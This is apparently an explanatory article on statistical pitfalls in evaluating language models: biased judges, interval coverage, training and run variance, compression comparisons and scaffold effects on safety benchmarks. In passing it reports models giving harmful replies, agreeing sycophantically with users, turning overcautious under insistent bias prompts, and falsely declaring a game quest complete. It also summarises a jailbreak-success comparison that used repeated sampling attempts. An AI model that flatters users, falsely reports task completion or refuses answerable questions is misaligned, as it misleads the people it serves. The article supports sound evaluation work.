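Suppose A and B both truly give harmful answers 20% of the time. The judge's specificity is 0.98 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.95 on A's answers and 0.75 on B's, perhaps because B surrounds its harmful instructions with disclaimers. This is differential error, meaning scoring error whose rate differs between the models.

Each model gives 1,000 replies, of which 200 are harmful and 800 are harmless. The judge flags 190 of A's harmful replies and 150 of B's, along with 16 harmless replies from each. The recorded rates are 20.6% for A and 16.6% for B, a gap of 4 percentage points between two equally harmful models.

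The next table shows what an evaluator would typically find, assuming the scores are independent samples. The z column gives the gap in standard errors, and the last column gives the chance of a statistically significant result.

| Prompts per model | z | p-value | 95% interval for the gap, in points | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.6 | 0.10 | −0.8 to 8.8 | 37% |
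| 2,000 | 3.3 | 0.001 | 1.6 to 6.4 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 7.3 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.9 to 5.1 | nearly 100% |

The true gap is zero throughout. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts while the artifact stays at 4 points, so more data makes the false finding more statistically significant. At 10,000 prompts, the interval is narrow and far from zero. It is a valid interval for the difference between the recorded rates, which is all the formula is designed to estimate.

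Pairing the scores doesn't help either, because it reduces noise but leaves the artifact. If both models answer the same prompts and their recorded scores have a correlation of 0.5, the paired test reaches z = 2.3 with only 500 prompts.

The same judge can also hide or reverse a real difference. In each row below, A's true rate is 20% and its recorded rate is 20.6%.

| B's true rate | B's recorded rate | Effect on the comparison |
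|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3% | Exaggerates B's advantage |
| 20% | 16.6% | Creates an advantage for B |
| 23% | 18.8% | Makes the more harmful model look safer |
| 25.5% | 20.6% | Hides B's disadvantage |
| 30% | 23.9% | Shrinks a 10-point gap to 3.3 points |

When two models have the same true rate p, the size of the artifact is

q_A − q_B = (Se_A − Se_B)p + (Sp_B − Sp_A)(1 − p)

When a behaviour is rare, differences in specificity matter far more than differences in sensitivity. At a true rate of 1%, a 20-point gap in sensitivity produces an artifact of 0.2 points, while a 1-point gap in specificity produces one of almost 1 point. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise finds that false positives dominate the bias when violations are rare. An evaluator who has time to check only some of the verdicts on a rarely harmful model should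 probably start with the flagged replies.

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still create a false difference between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, but the recorded rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second. The judge makes equally many mistakes on both, but on the second system more of them are failed attacks marked as successes.

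High agreement with human raters is not enough either. In the 20% example above, the judge rates 95% of all replies correctly, and its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.85 out of a maximum of 1. Many researchers would report that as almost perfect agreement and test the judge's scores directly. Arawjo (2026) simulated biased judges in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* and found a false-positive rate of about 37% in yes-or-no data at a kappa of 0.81.

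Hiding the models' names from the judge removes one source of favouritism, but it doesn't make the judge's errors equal across models, because the replies still differ. Van Smeden and colleagues give a medical parallel. Researchers may ask people about their family history before anyone has fallen ill, so that the illness cannot influence the answers. But people with a strong family history may remember it more accurately, and they are also more likely to fall ill.

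Even when scores are equally noisy for two models, a cut-off can misclassify one model's responses more often. Suppose a judge rates harmfulness from 0 to 10 with the same random noise for models A and B, and the evaluator counts scores of 5 or more as harmful. If A's refusals deserve a 1 and B's more talkative refusals deserve a 4, the noise will push many more of B's refusals to 5 or above.

For these reasons, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on testing models against attack, calls a comparison of attack success rates valid only if the judge has equal true-positive and false-positive rates on both systems. The attack success rates also have to measure the same thing. Exact equality is hard for any judge to achieve, so in practice the judge's errors on the two systems have to be similar enough that the artifact is small compared with the reported gap.

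### Why resampling does not help

The bootstrap is known for needing few assumptions, but it cannot detect the judge's errors because it draws its new samples from the recorded table. If the judge labeled one of B's harmful replies "safe", the reply counts as safe every time the bootstrap draws that row.

With 2,000 prompts in the 20% example, the judge misses about 100 of B's harmful replies and 20 of A's. A typical resample of 2,000 rows will again include about 100 missed replies for B, give or take 10 or so, and about 20 for A. The resampled differences therefore cluster around the false gap of 4 points. Resampling cannot reveal how far the verdicts are off, because the table contains no second, correct verdict on the replies that the judge misread.

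Resampling whole templates instead of single prompts widens the interval if the judge's mistakes cluster in certain templates. The wider interval may stop the false gap from reaching significance, but it is still centred on that gap.

### Which checks can reveal which faults

Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the remedy depends on the source of the variability, and that adding items does not help if the problem is disagreement between raters. Adding items does not correct faults in the instrument either.

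| Check | What it can reveal | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| More items | A gap that came from an unlucky choice of prompts | Any fault that affects the new items in the same way |
| Repeated runs | Randomness in the replies, unstable servers, a judge that changes its mind | Any fault that recurs on every run |
| A deliberate change of instrument | Effects of the prompt format, token limit, parser, harness or choice of judge | Any fault that the old and new instruments share |
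| Outside labels | Verdicts that are consistently wrong | Mistakes that the labellers also make |

New items help only if they differ enough from the old ones. Another two hundred prompts about a neighbour's front door would have the same ambiguity as the first two hundred, but prompts from a new template might expose it.

Repeated runs are more informative if the evaluator separates the sources of variation. Scoring the same saved replies twice measures only the judge's inconsistency, while generating and scoring new replies also captures the model's randomness. Neither check will detect a parser that always overlooks answers in bold type, because it makes the same error in every run.

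Changing the instrument would reveal the problem with that parser, because a different parser would extract different answers from the same text. The evaluator would then know that the choice of parser matters, but would still have to read some replies to find out which parser is right.

Outside labels are the only check in the table that compares the scores with something close to the truth, and some results mean little without them. If a judge flags none of 500 replies, the exact 95% interval for the recorded rate has an upper limit of 0.74%. If that judge catches only one in five harmful replies (a sensitivity of 0.2) and never flags a harmless one, the true rate could be as high as 3.7%. The evaluator can learn the sensitivity only from labelled harmful replies, which is why *Catching One in Five* argues that a 0% rate from a judge sets no limit on the true rate without independent human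 data.

### Whether a richer statistical model could absorb the error

Even a more complex model could not estimate both the judge's error rates and the models' true rates from the paired table alone. With two models and one judge, there are at least six unknowns: two true rates, two sensitivities and two specificities. The table supplies only three independent numbers, because its four shares must add up to 100%.

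Many combinations of judge error and real gap therefore fit the table equally well. The recorded rates of 20.6% and 16.6% could come from a flawless judge and a real gap of 4 points, or from the faulty judge and no real gap. Testing more prompts would make the recorded rates more precise, but it would not favour either explanation.

A Bayesian analysis will still produce an answer, because it starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about the error rates before seeing the data. If the table contains no information about the errors, the answer will depend on the prior no matter how many prompts there are. This can be reasonable if the prior comes from earlier audits of the same judge. Otherwise, the answer is mostly the evaluator's own guess, stated more precisely than the evidence supports.

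Adding more columns to the table, such as reply length, helps only if the evaluator knows something about how they affect the judge's mistakes. An evaluator might find that the judge flags long replies more often. But long replies may really be more harmful, and adjusting for length would then remove part of a true difference.

A richer model works when the evaluator has a source for that information. Human labels on a sample of replies can supply the error rates, and the evaluator can then solve the misclassification formula for the true rate. The labels need to cover both models, because using one set of error rates for both assumes what *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance, meaning that the judge has the same error rates on every model. In the 20% example, an evaluator who labelled only A's replies and applied the resulting sensitivity of 0.95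 to both models would estimate 20% for A and 15.7% for B, widening the false gap from 4 points to 4.3.

An evaluator can also use assumptions to estimate the true rate of harmful replies and the judges' error rates. If three judges each give a yes-or-no verdict on one model's replies, there are eight possible patterns of verdicts. The shares of replies with each pattern must add up to one, so only seven of them are independent. The true rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity make seven unknowns. The evaluator can solve for all of them by assuming that each judge is better than chance and that the judges make their mistakes independently, both among harmful replies and among harmless ones. The second assumption is doubtful when the judges are language models. If long refusals mislead all three judges into a verdict of harmful, the evaluator will count their agreement as evidence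 of harm.

A more modest approach is to assume a limit on the judge's error and calculate how much of the gap it could explain. If the judge's specificity is equal on both models and its sensitivities differ by at most 5 points, error could create a gap of no more than 1 point at a true rate of 20%. An interval of 2.9 to 5.1 points would then indicate a real difference. In the example this conclusion would be wrong, because the sensitivities differ by 20 points, but stating the assumed limit at least lets readers dispute it.

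*Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* notes that an analysis can undo the bias if enough is known about the error, but that the corrected estimate will be more variable. Solving for the true rate means dividing by Se + Sp − 1, so if this factor is 0.2 for a judge, the corrected rate has five times the sampling error of the uncorrected rate, even before including any uncertainty about the factor.

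### Using the same tests to find a fault

The tests can detect an artifact if the evaluator holds the model fixed and varies the instrument. The table's two columns then contain one model's scores under two instruments, so a difference between models cannot explain a lopsided split.

In the case where the judge misread 20 of B's refusals, the developer gives B's 500 saved replies to a second scorer, who scores them all correctly. The two scorers disagree on 20 replies, all of which the first judge labeled "unsafe" and the second labeled "safe". The exact McNemar test on these disagreements gives p = 2/2²⁰, or about 0.000002. The same test gave p = 0.013 for the false difference between A and B.

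The developer should also rescore A's replies. If the new scorer raises both models' scores by the same amount, the old judge was too strict but the comparison stands. To test this, the developer can subtract the change in A's score from the change in B's on each prompt and put a paired interval around the average. In this case A's scores don't change and B's safe rate rises by 4 points, which accounts for the entire original gap.

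Some changes, such as a new prompt format or a higher token limit, require new replies, and two runs of a model will differ a little even under identical settings. McNemar's test can account for this variation because random changes are equally likely to go in either direction.

Chouldechova and colleagues used a design of this kind to examine a published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. One method, which varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words, had a success rate of 89%, and the other had 31%. But the first method had 392 attempts at each prompt, while the second was scored on only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

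They sampled 49 replies to each of the same 100 prompts under each of 49 settings, using the 7B and 13B versions of the model. The success rate for single attempts stayed at about 20% under almost every setting. When a prompt counted as a success if any one of its 49 replies succeeded, the rate rose as the settings became more random. Most of the settings' apparent effect had come from the rule for counting successes.

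A significant result from such a design shows that the instrument affects the score, but a non-significant result may only mean that both instruments have the same fault.

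## How the tests' error rates hold up in simulations and repeated runs

A biased judge can make 95% intervals miss the true value too often and make tests at the 5% level give too many false positives. The intervals and tests can also be unreliable when every score is correct, if the benchmark is too small for the formulas to be accurate or the scores vary in ways the formulas leave out.

### Small benchmarks

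Simulation is a good way to check an interval because the researcher sets the true value and can count how often the interval contains it. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) did this for small benchmarks in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, lets evaluators treat an average over many items as normally distributed.) They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 sets of right and wrong answers to benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions.

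With 100 questions, the normal (Wald) 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The other rows of this table come from an exact calculation for the same set-up:

| Questions | Share of 95% normal intervals that contain the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 30 | 87% |
| 100 | 92.5% |

Most of the shortfall comes from scores of zero and perfect scores. If all true rates are equally likely, all possible scores are too, so half of all three-question tests end with no answers right or all of them right. The normal interval then has zero width and misses the true rate. Such scores occur in about 2% of tests with 100 questions.

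These are averages over all true rates, and the interval does much better in the middle of the range. For a model with a true rate of 50%, its coverage is about 96% with only 30 questions. But if a model gives unsafe replies to 1% of prompts, a test with 100 prompts will find none 37% of the time, and the normal interval will contain the true rate in only about 63% of tests. Coverage on safety benchmarks for rare behaviours is therefore lower than the simulated average.

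Coverage was also too low for bootstrap intervals, which likewise have zero width after a perfect score. For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all true rates as equally likely. In the set-up above, the Wilson interval's coverage is about 96% with three questions and 95% with ten. When questions came in groups, even Miller's clustered standard errors gave poor coverage in small samples, and only a Bayesian model of the groups gave the right coverage. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals for comparing two models, preferably ones that account for the pairing.

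In the main simulations, the Bayesian intervals assumed the same distribution of true rates that had generated the data. This gave them an advantage, because it guarantees correct coverage on average. When the simulated models were instead mostly strong or mostly weak, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones. The Wilson interval had no such advantage, so the case for it is stronger.

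Paired comparisons can go wrong in the same way. Suppose A and B disagree on only four of 100 prompts, and A is safe on all four. The paired normal interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 7.8 percentage points, and the plain chi-square form of McNemar's test gives p = 0.046. But if the models were equally safe, all four disagreements would favor the same model one time in eight, so the exact p-value is 0.125. The exact test is too conservative in larger samples, but it is the safer choice with so few disagreements.

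This matters little for the developer's 500 prompts, where the methods gave nearly the same answers. Bowyer and colleagues accept that intervals based on the normal approximation work well with thousands of items, but they decline to name a minimum number of items because it would depend too much on the case.

### Training the same model again

All of these intervals describe the uncertainty from the items and the replies. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found a larger source of variation while training existing models to reason in Greek. They had spent several weeks comparing training recipes, usually with one trained model per recipe. They then trained one configuration of an Alibaba Qwen model three times, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values of the newly added weights and the order of the training data.

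The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 percentage points. They answered the same questions, and each always chose its highest-scoring next word, so the spread came from training.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the 95% margin of sampling error for a benchmark of 1,000 items at ±3.4 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.7 points. The standard deviation between the three trainings was larger, at 4.4 points. The differences they had been interpreting from single runs were all smaller than 7.7 points, and the experiment overturned five conclusions they had already written down. They calculate that a reliable comparison would take about 11 trainings per recipe for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points, both more than they had the resources to run.

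Three training runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. The 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, and the estimate comes from one kind of model. Two of the scores were almost identical, so the variation may come from an occasional bad run rather than regular differences between runs. The low-scoring model also left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so it may have lost some points because of the format of its answers rather than its reasoning.

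Even so, the experiment casts doubt on any claim that one training recipe is better than another if the claim rests on a single model from each. Suppose two models come from the same recipe and disagree on 15% of 1,000 items. In a paired test, any gap above 2.4 points will be significant. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, about 70% of such pairs will exceed that gap. If the standard deviation is only 2.3 points, about half still will. The test would usually be right that the two models differ, but it would always be wrong to conclude that their recipes differ, because both models come from the same one.

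Variation between training runs doesn't undermine the developer's comparison of A and B, because users will receive exactly those weights. A paired test on the items can show that B is less safe than A, but not that B's training method is less safe than A's, because the developer has only one model from each method. To support a claim about the methods, the developer would have to train several models with each one and treat each trained model as one observation. The only accuracy effect that survived in the Greek study, a difference of 6.9 points between two kinds of recipe, came from a comparison of 15 separately trained models.

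### Running a finished model again

A finished model's score also changes from run to run if the model chooses its words partly at random. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, ran each model three times on every benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point, but on a benchmark of 100 questions the standard deviation was as high as 4.2 points.

Measures based on few problems can vary much more. *When Elo Lies* (2026) used the chess rating system Elo to rate models on eight programming contests. MiniMax-M2 got ratings of 1832, 1503 and 1483 in three runs on the same problems, while Kimi K2's ratings stayed within about 30 points.

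For an ordinary accuracy score, the binomial standard error already includes this variation. A single run records one of the model's possible replies to each question, so the variance formula p(1 − p)/n covers chance in both the choice of questions and the replies. With 100 questions and a score of 50%, the standard error is 5 points, and a run-to-run standard deviation of 4.2 points is part of that figure, provided that the randomness in one reply is independent of the randomness in the others. A training seed can shift the answers to many questions together, and the binomial formula doesn't account for that.

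Setting the temperature to zero makes a model always pick its highest-scoring next word, but it doesn't remove all the variation between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran each of its agents (models that work through a task in many steps) ten times. Success rates still varied at temperature zero, and for some agents they varied more than at higher temperatures. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, describes temperature zero as greatly reducing variance without eliminating it. Both could be right, since one changed word early in an agent's work can alter every later step.

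*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimated how much rerunning several models on a programming benchmark could reduce the standard error of their scores. Between 59% and 95% of the variance in the scores came from differences between problems, so even unlimited reruns would have reduced the standard error by only 3% to 23%. An evaluator with money for more runs would usually do better to spend it on more problems, if suitable ones exist.

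Evaluators often rerun small tests. In 2025, for example, the company Artificial Analysis ran the 30 problems of AIME25, a mathematics competition, ten times. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns against counting such repeats as new items in McNemar's test. If the developer reruns A and B ten times at temperature zero and gets the same replies each time, counting the repeats as new items turns the 40 and 20 discordant prompts into 400 and 200. The p-value falls from about 0.01 to less than one in a trillion, although the developer has learned nothing new about the models. Miller's remedy of averaging the runs for each prompt avoids this.

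### Equal scores with different answers

Developers often compress a model by quantization, which stores its weights at lower numerical precision, and then report that its score has hardly changed. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 public comparisons with item-level results, most of them between a compressed model and its original. A median of 12% of items switched between right and wrong, but most of these changes cancelled out, so the median change in score was 2.2 points.

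Singh presents an extreme case in which compression broke 34 correct answers on 198 questions and fixed 34 wrong ones. The score was unchanged and McNemar's test gave p = 1, even though just over a third of the answers had switched between right and wrong. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) found a similar pattern when a 7-billion-parameter model used software tools in Polish. Going from 8-bit to 3-bit precision changed the outcome on 15 of 67 tasks (22%), with seven losses and eight gains. The p-value was again 1. Going from 8-bit to 2-bit precision produced 21 losses and one gain, which the test detected easily. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) also reports that compressed models usually behave differently even when their accuracy is preserved.

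McNemar's test is working properly in these cases, because it only measures whether the changes favour one side. That may be enough for someone who cares only about total accuracy, but a safety team may care which prompts changed. If a compressed model starts answering 34 dangerous prompts and refusing 34 others, its unsafe rate stays the same, but earlier checks of individual prompts no longer apply. The team can report the two discordant counts, which the test already uses, next to the p-value. Running the original model twice would show how many of the changes are ordinary variation between runs.

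Changes that cancel out still add noise, which lowers the test's power. With 67 tasks and 22% disagreement, a difference had to be about 15 points or more for the Polish study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Larger benchmarks can also be too small to reliably detect small differences between models. Singh compressed Qwen2.5-7B with two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, and tested both versions on 1,000 GSM8K problems. Their average scores differed by 0.58 points, but on 17.7% of the problems one version was marked correct and the other wrong. At that rate of disagreement, detecting a true 2-point difference with 80% power requires about 3,460 problems, and GSM8K's usual test set has only about 1,300.

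Showing that the methods are equivalent to within 2 points is no easier. Singh's formula gives 2,730 problems for 80% power if the true difference is zero, but this appears to be too low. An equivalence test has to pass in both directions, and with 2,730 problems it would do so only about 60% of the time. Reaching 80% would take about 3,780 problems.

In about 71% of the 1,707 public comparisons, the data showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. The number of items needed depends on how often the models disagree, which has little to do with how hard the benchmark is. According to Singh's figures, MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, needs almost three times as many items as GPQA, a harder set of science questions, because compression changes more of the verdicts on MMLU.

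Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None had a margin set in advance, and none came with item-level results for the tasks in question, so outsiders could not run a paired test. The claims could still be true. Of the 11 that Singh could assess, ten used enough items to meet the 2-point standard, though that standard relies on the low formula.

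The distinction between recipes and finished models also applies to compression. GPTQ and AWQ both use a sample of text to decide how to compress the weights. Singh compared them using five different samples for each of eight combinations of model and benchmark. In five of the eight, the better method depended on the sample. Testing two compressed models can show which of them is better, but researchers need several samples of text to support a claim about the methods.

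### Raters who score many items

Tests that rely on human ratings have another source of dependence, because one person usually rates many items. Twenty ratings from one strict rater contain less information than ratings from 20 different people, just as prompts made from one template contain less information than unrelated prompts. A calculation that treats one rater's ratings as independent will overstate the test's power and give p-values that are too low.

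In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by resampling real ratings. They built two artificial models from the ratings, one that matched the human raters and one with random changes to 30% of its responses. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that made the difference between the models significant.

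One of the study's datasets contains social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. The difference in accuracy became significant at 500 ratings when the simulation ignored who had rated what, but only at 2,500 when it kept each batch and its raters together. For a measure based on the average error, the number rose from 500 to 1,000. These increases are approximate because the study tested only a few numbers of ratings, and none between 1,000 and 2,500.

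A second dataset has 350 conversations that all 123 raters scored for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation ignored the raters' habits across conversations and 0.045 when it included them. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05, though the second is close to it.

An earlier study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), found that common practice collects too few responses per item, and that even five to ten are too few for many common measures. Its simulation treated the ratings of different items as independent, so the true requirement is probably higher.

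### What more runs can and cannot repair

Suppose a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the instrument also lowers every score by 4 points. The typical error of an average over R runs is then

√(4² + 3²/R)

The total error is 5 points for one run and 4.1 for nine, and more runs cannot bring it below 4. But an evaluator who looks only at the spread between runs will see the standard error fall from 3 points to 1 and may conclude that the score is nearly right.

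Repetition reduces random error if the evaluator repeats the step that introduces the randomness, which may be the training, the replies or the grading. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), language models graded the same homework from 23 students five times. GPT-4.1 gave the same total every time for 65% of the students, and GPT-5 did so for only 13%. Averaging each student's five grades would remove much of this variation.

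During the compression experiments, Singh found that changing the filter that extracts the final answer raised one model's GSM8K accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same output. Repetition could not have corrected the lower score, because rescoring that output with the first filter would have returned 23.2% every time.

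## Experiments that change the question format and hold the model fixed

Singh's two answer filters gave different scores to the same model output. An evaluator can also change the input, such as the answer options or the instructions, and compare the model's scores on each version.

### Six models, with and without scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks and publicly registered the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. XSTest/OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. The fourth, which Gringras added to the plan later, tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes.

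The models answered each item directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model in extra steps. In ReAct, the model reasons and can use simple tools before answering. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer and the first copy may revise it. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate worker calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

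After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. The share of safe answers was 75.9% for direct questions, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. The drops for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold are statistically significant, but they also pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2 percentage points. The map-reduce drop of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1) is far outside that margin. These averages are only rough, because "safe" means something different on each benchmark. Map-reduce lowered scores by about 19 points on TruthfulQA and 8 on BBQ, but raised them by about 7 on XSTest/OR-Bench.

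Gringras then logged the messages inside 150 map-reduce runs. In 75 of them, the question passed to the splitting step included answer options. The workers almost never received any options, since option markers appeared in only 8 of their 423 prompts. The final call included the original question and its options, but it also used the workers' notes, which were almost always written without the options.

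To test whether this mattered, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt for 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ.

| Safe answers out of 200 | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

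Across the five models, map-reduce lost 173 safe answers, and restoring the options regained 103 of them, or 60%. The share ranged from 91% for Opus to none for Llama 4. Some of the gain may have other causes, because the new prompts also told the workers to consider the options and Gringras ran this version separately. Longer reasoning probably did not cause the original loss. On a similar set of 200 questions, having models reason at length without splitting the task changed scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points.

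This scaffold gives worse answers to multiple-choice questions, but much of the drop came from a missing list of options. The drop is therefore poor evidence that map-reduce makes models more biased or less truthful in general.

The wording of a scaffold's instructions can matter as much as its structure. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls at four and changed only how insistent the prompts were about checking for bias. Neutral prompts changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model, while the most insistent ones lowered it by 2.3 points (Opus) to 22 points (Mistral). Most of the loss came from passages that contain the answer, where the share of "can't tell" replies rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. The models had become too cautious, which BBQ's accuracy score does not distinguish from prejudice. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, the forum post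 in which Gringras first described the study in February, therefore seems misleading in presenting the loss as worsening bias.

### Opposite changes that cancel

On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce hardly changed the average. The table shows how often each model resisted agreeing with the user. It leaves out Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which has no valid sycophancy data.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
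|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The average effect is not statistically significant (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests), but Opus's lead over Llama 4 shrinks from 38 points when the models answer directly to 2.4 points under map-reduce.

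Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. Opus repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions for half of the items, and Llama 4 did so for about a quarter. Opus resisted agreeing with the user 19% of the time when it repeated their views and 46% of the time when it left them out. The registered plan did not include this analysis, and Opus may have agreed with the user on the same items even without repeating their views.

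Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and acknowledges that small design choices could have favoured it. Without Opus, the overall map-reduce drop is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, so the main result does not depend on including that model.

### The same questions with and without options

Because of the missing options, Gringras compared the two answer formats in a separate experiment, fixing the design before collecting data but not registering it publicly. Five models answered 220 questions twice, once with options and once in their own words. A BBQ item might describe a grandfather and his grandson outside a shop and ask which of them was struggling with his phone. In multiple-choice form, the options would be the two people and "can't be determined". In open-ended form, the model has to say without that prompt that the passage doesn't give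 the answer.

| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

In the open-ended format, the models scored about 5 to 20 points higher on all three safety benchmarks and lower on MMLU. Each model also answered every question through a scaffold that showed the full question to every call, which made little difference. With answer options, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both directly and through the scaffold. Without options, they gave 843 directly and 837 through the scaffold.

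The format also changed which model came out ahead. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 beat Opus by 57% to 42% with options, and Opus beat GPT-5.2 by 75% to 60% without them. Each percentage comes from 140 answers, to 70 questions asked in two ways. An unpaired test that treated the answers as independent would give a p-value of about 0.01 for each lead, but the evidence is probably weaker than that because each question was used twice. Still, an evaluator who used only one format could easily have reported a significant lead for whichever model that format favored.

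The two formats were also scored differently. A program extracted the chosen option from the multiple-choice answers, while a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the open-ended answers using separate instructions for each benchmark. The gaps therefore reflect the whole protocol, including the scoring, and cannot be attributed to changes in the models' behaviour alone.

The February post argued that a lenient judge could not explain the gaps, because leniency would also have raised the open-ended scores on MMLU and the AI facts. That argument is weak because the judge had different instructions for each benchmark, so it could be lenient about sycophancy and strict about MMLU. The AI facts are little help as a control because there are only ten questions, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −16 to +15 points.

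Opus 4.6 checked 30 of the judge's verdicts on open-ended BBQ replies and found none too lenient. But if the judge had wrongly passed 5% of replies, enough to create the whole BBQ gap, a random sample of 30 would have contained none of those mistakes about one time in five. Gringras now says that blind rescoring by people would be a stronger check.

Three of the 50 MMLU questions still referred to a list of options after the options had been removed. Without those three, the multiple-choice advantage in direct answers falls from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

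### Why the February figures differ

The BBQ gap was 16.2 points in the February post and 4.8 points in the version of 1 October. The gap changed because the multiple-choice score was 83.0% in the February post and 94.3% in the October version. The open-ended score was 99.2% in both, and the scores for the other four sets of questions were also unchanged.

The October paper does not explain the 11.3-point revision, which is equivalent to moving about 68 of the 600 multiple-choice answers from unsafe to safe. A correction to how the software extracted or marked the answers could account for it, but this is a guess. The revision is more than twice as large as the remaining gap.

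Several figures from the scaffold study also changed. The most important is the generalizability coefficient, which estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well differences between the models' average scores would hold up with other benchmarks and scaffolds. It was 0.000 in February and is now 0.251.

Here the cause is clearer. The October paper also calculates the coefficient from the data before exclusions and gets 0.00, with almost the same interval as in February. The largest exclusion removed 2,000 sycophancy answers that were recorded as Gemini 3 Pro's but came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro had no sycophancy score and dropped out of the calculation.

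That probably explains most of the change. In February, Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest sycophancy score of the six models, at 6%, although its direct answers on the other three benchmarks were safe about 90% of the time. Such uneven results make an average score look unreliable.

The new coefficient is hardly more informative, because its 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879. Gringras concludes that a single average safety score should not decide whether to release a model, a conclusion that doesn't depend on which version is right. The October paper also drops the post's claim that the scaffold effect was really a format effect, and now says that the experiments cannot separate the effect of format from that of poorer reasoning.

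### Four choices in a text adventure

Most of these benchmarks have fixed answer keys, but honesty is harder to score because an evaluator has to know what was true when the model made a claim. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026) addresses this with a text adventure whose software tracks where the target is and whether the player can reach it. The player, always the model GLM-5.2, explores on a limited budget and can end the game by declaring its quest complete or unreachable. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, narrates the game and translates the player's sentences into moves.

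The game ends in a win as soon as the player completes the quest. A player who declares the quest complete is therefore always wrong, and no judge is needed to check this.

Bronder varied four features of the game. In the table, a firm claim is a declaration that the quest is complete or unreachable.

| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts available | Two: 38 firm claims in 40 games | Three: 7 firm claims in 40 games |
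| Rule for winning | Hidden: 18 false verdicts in 59 games | Explained: 0 false verdicts in 58 games |
| Display of the budget | A number: 23 firm claims in 60 games | A fading lantern: 9 firm claims in 60 games |
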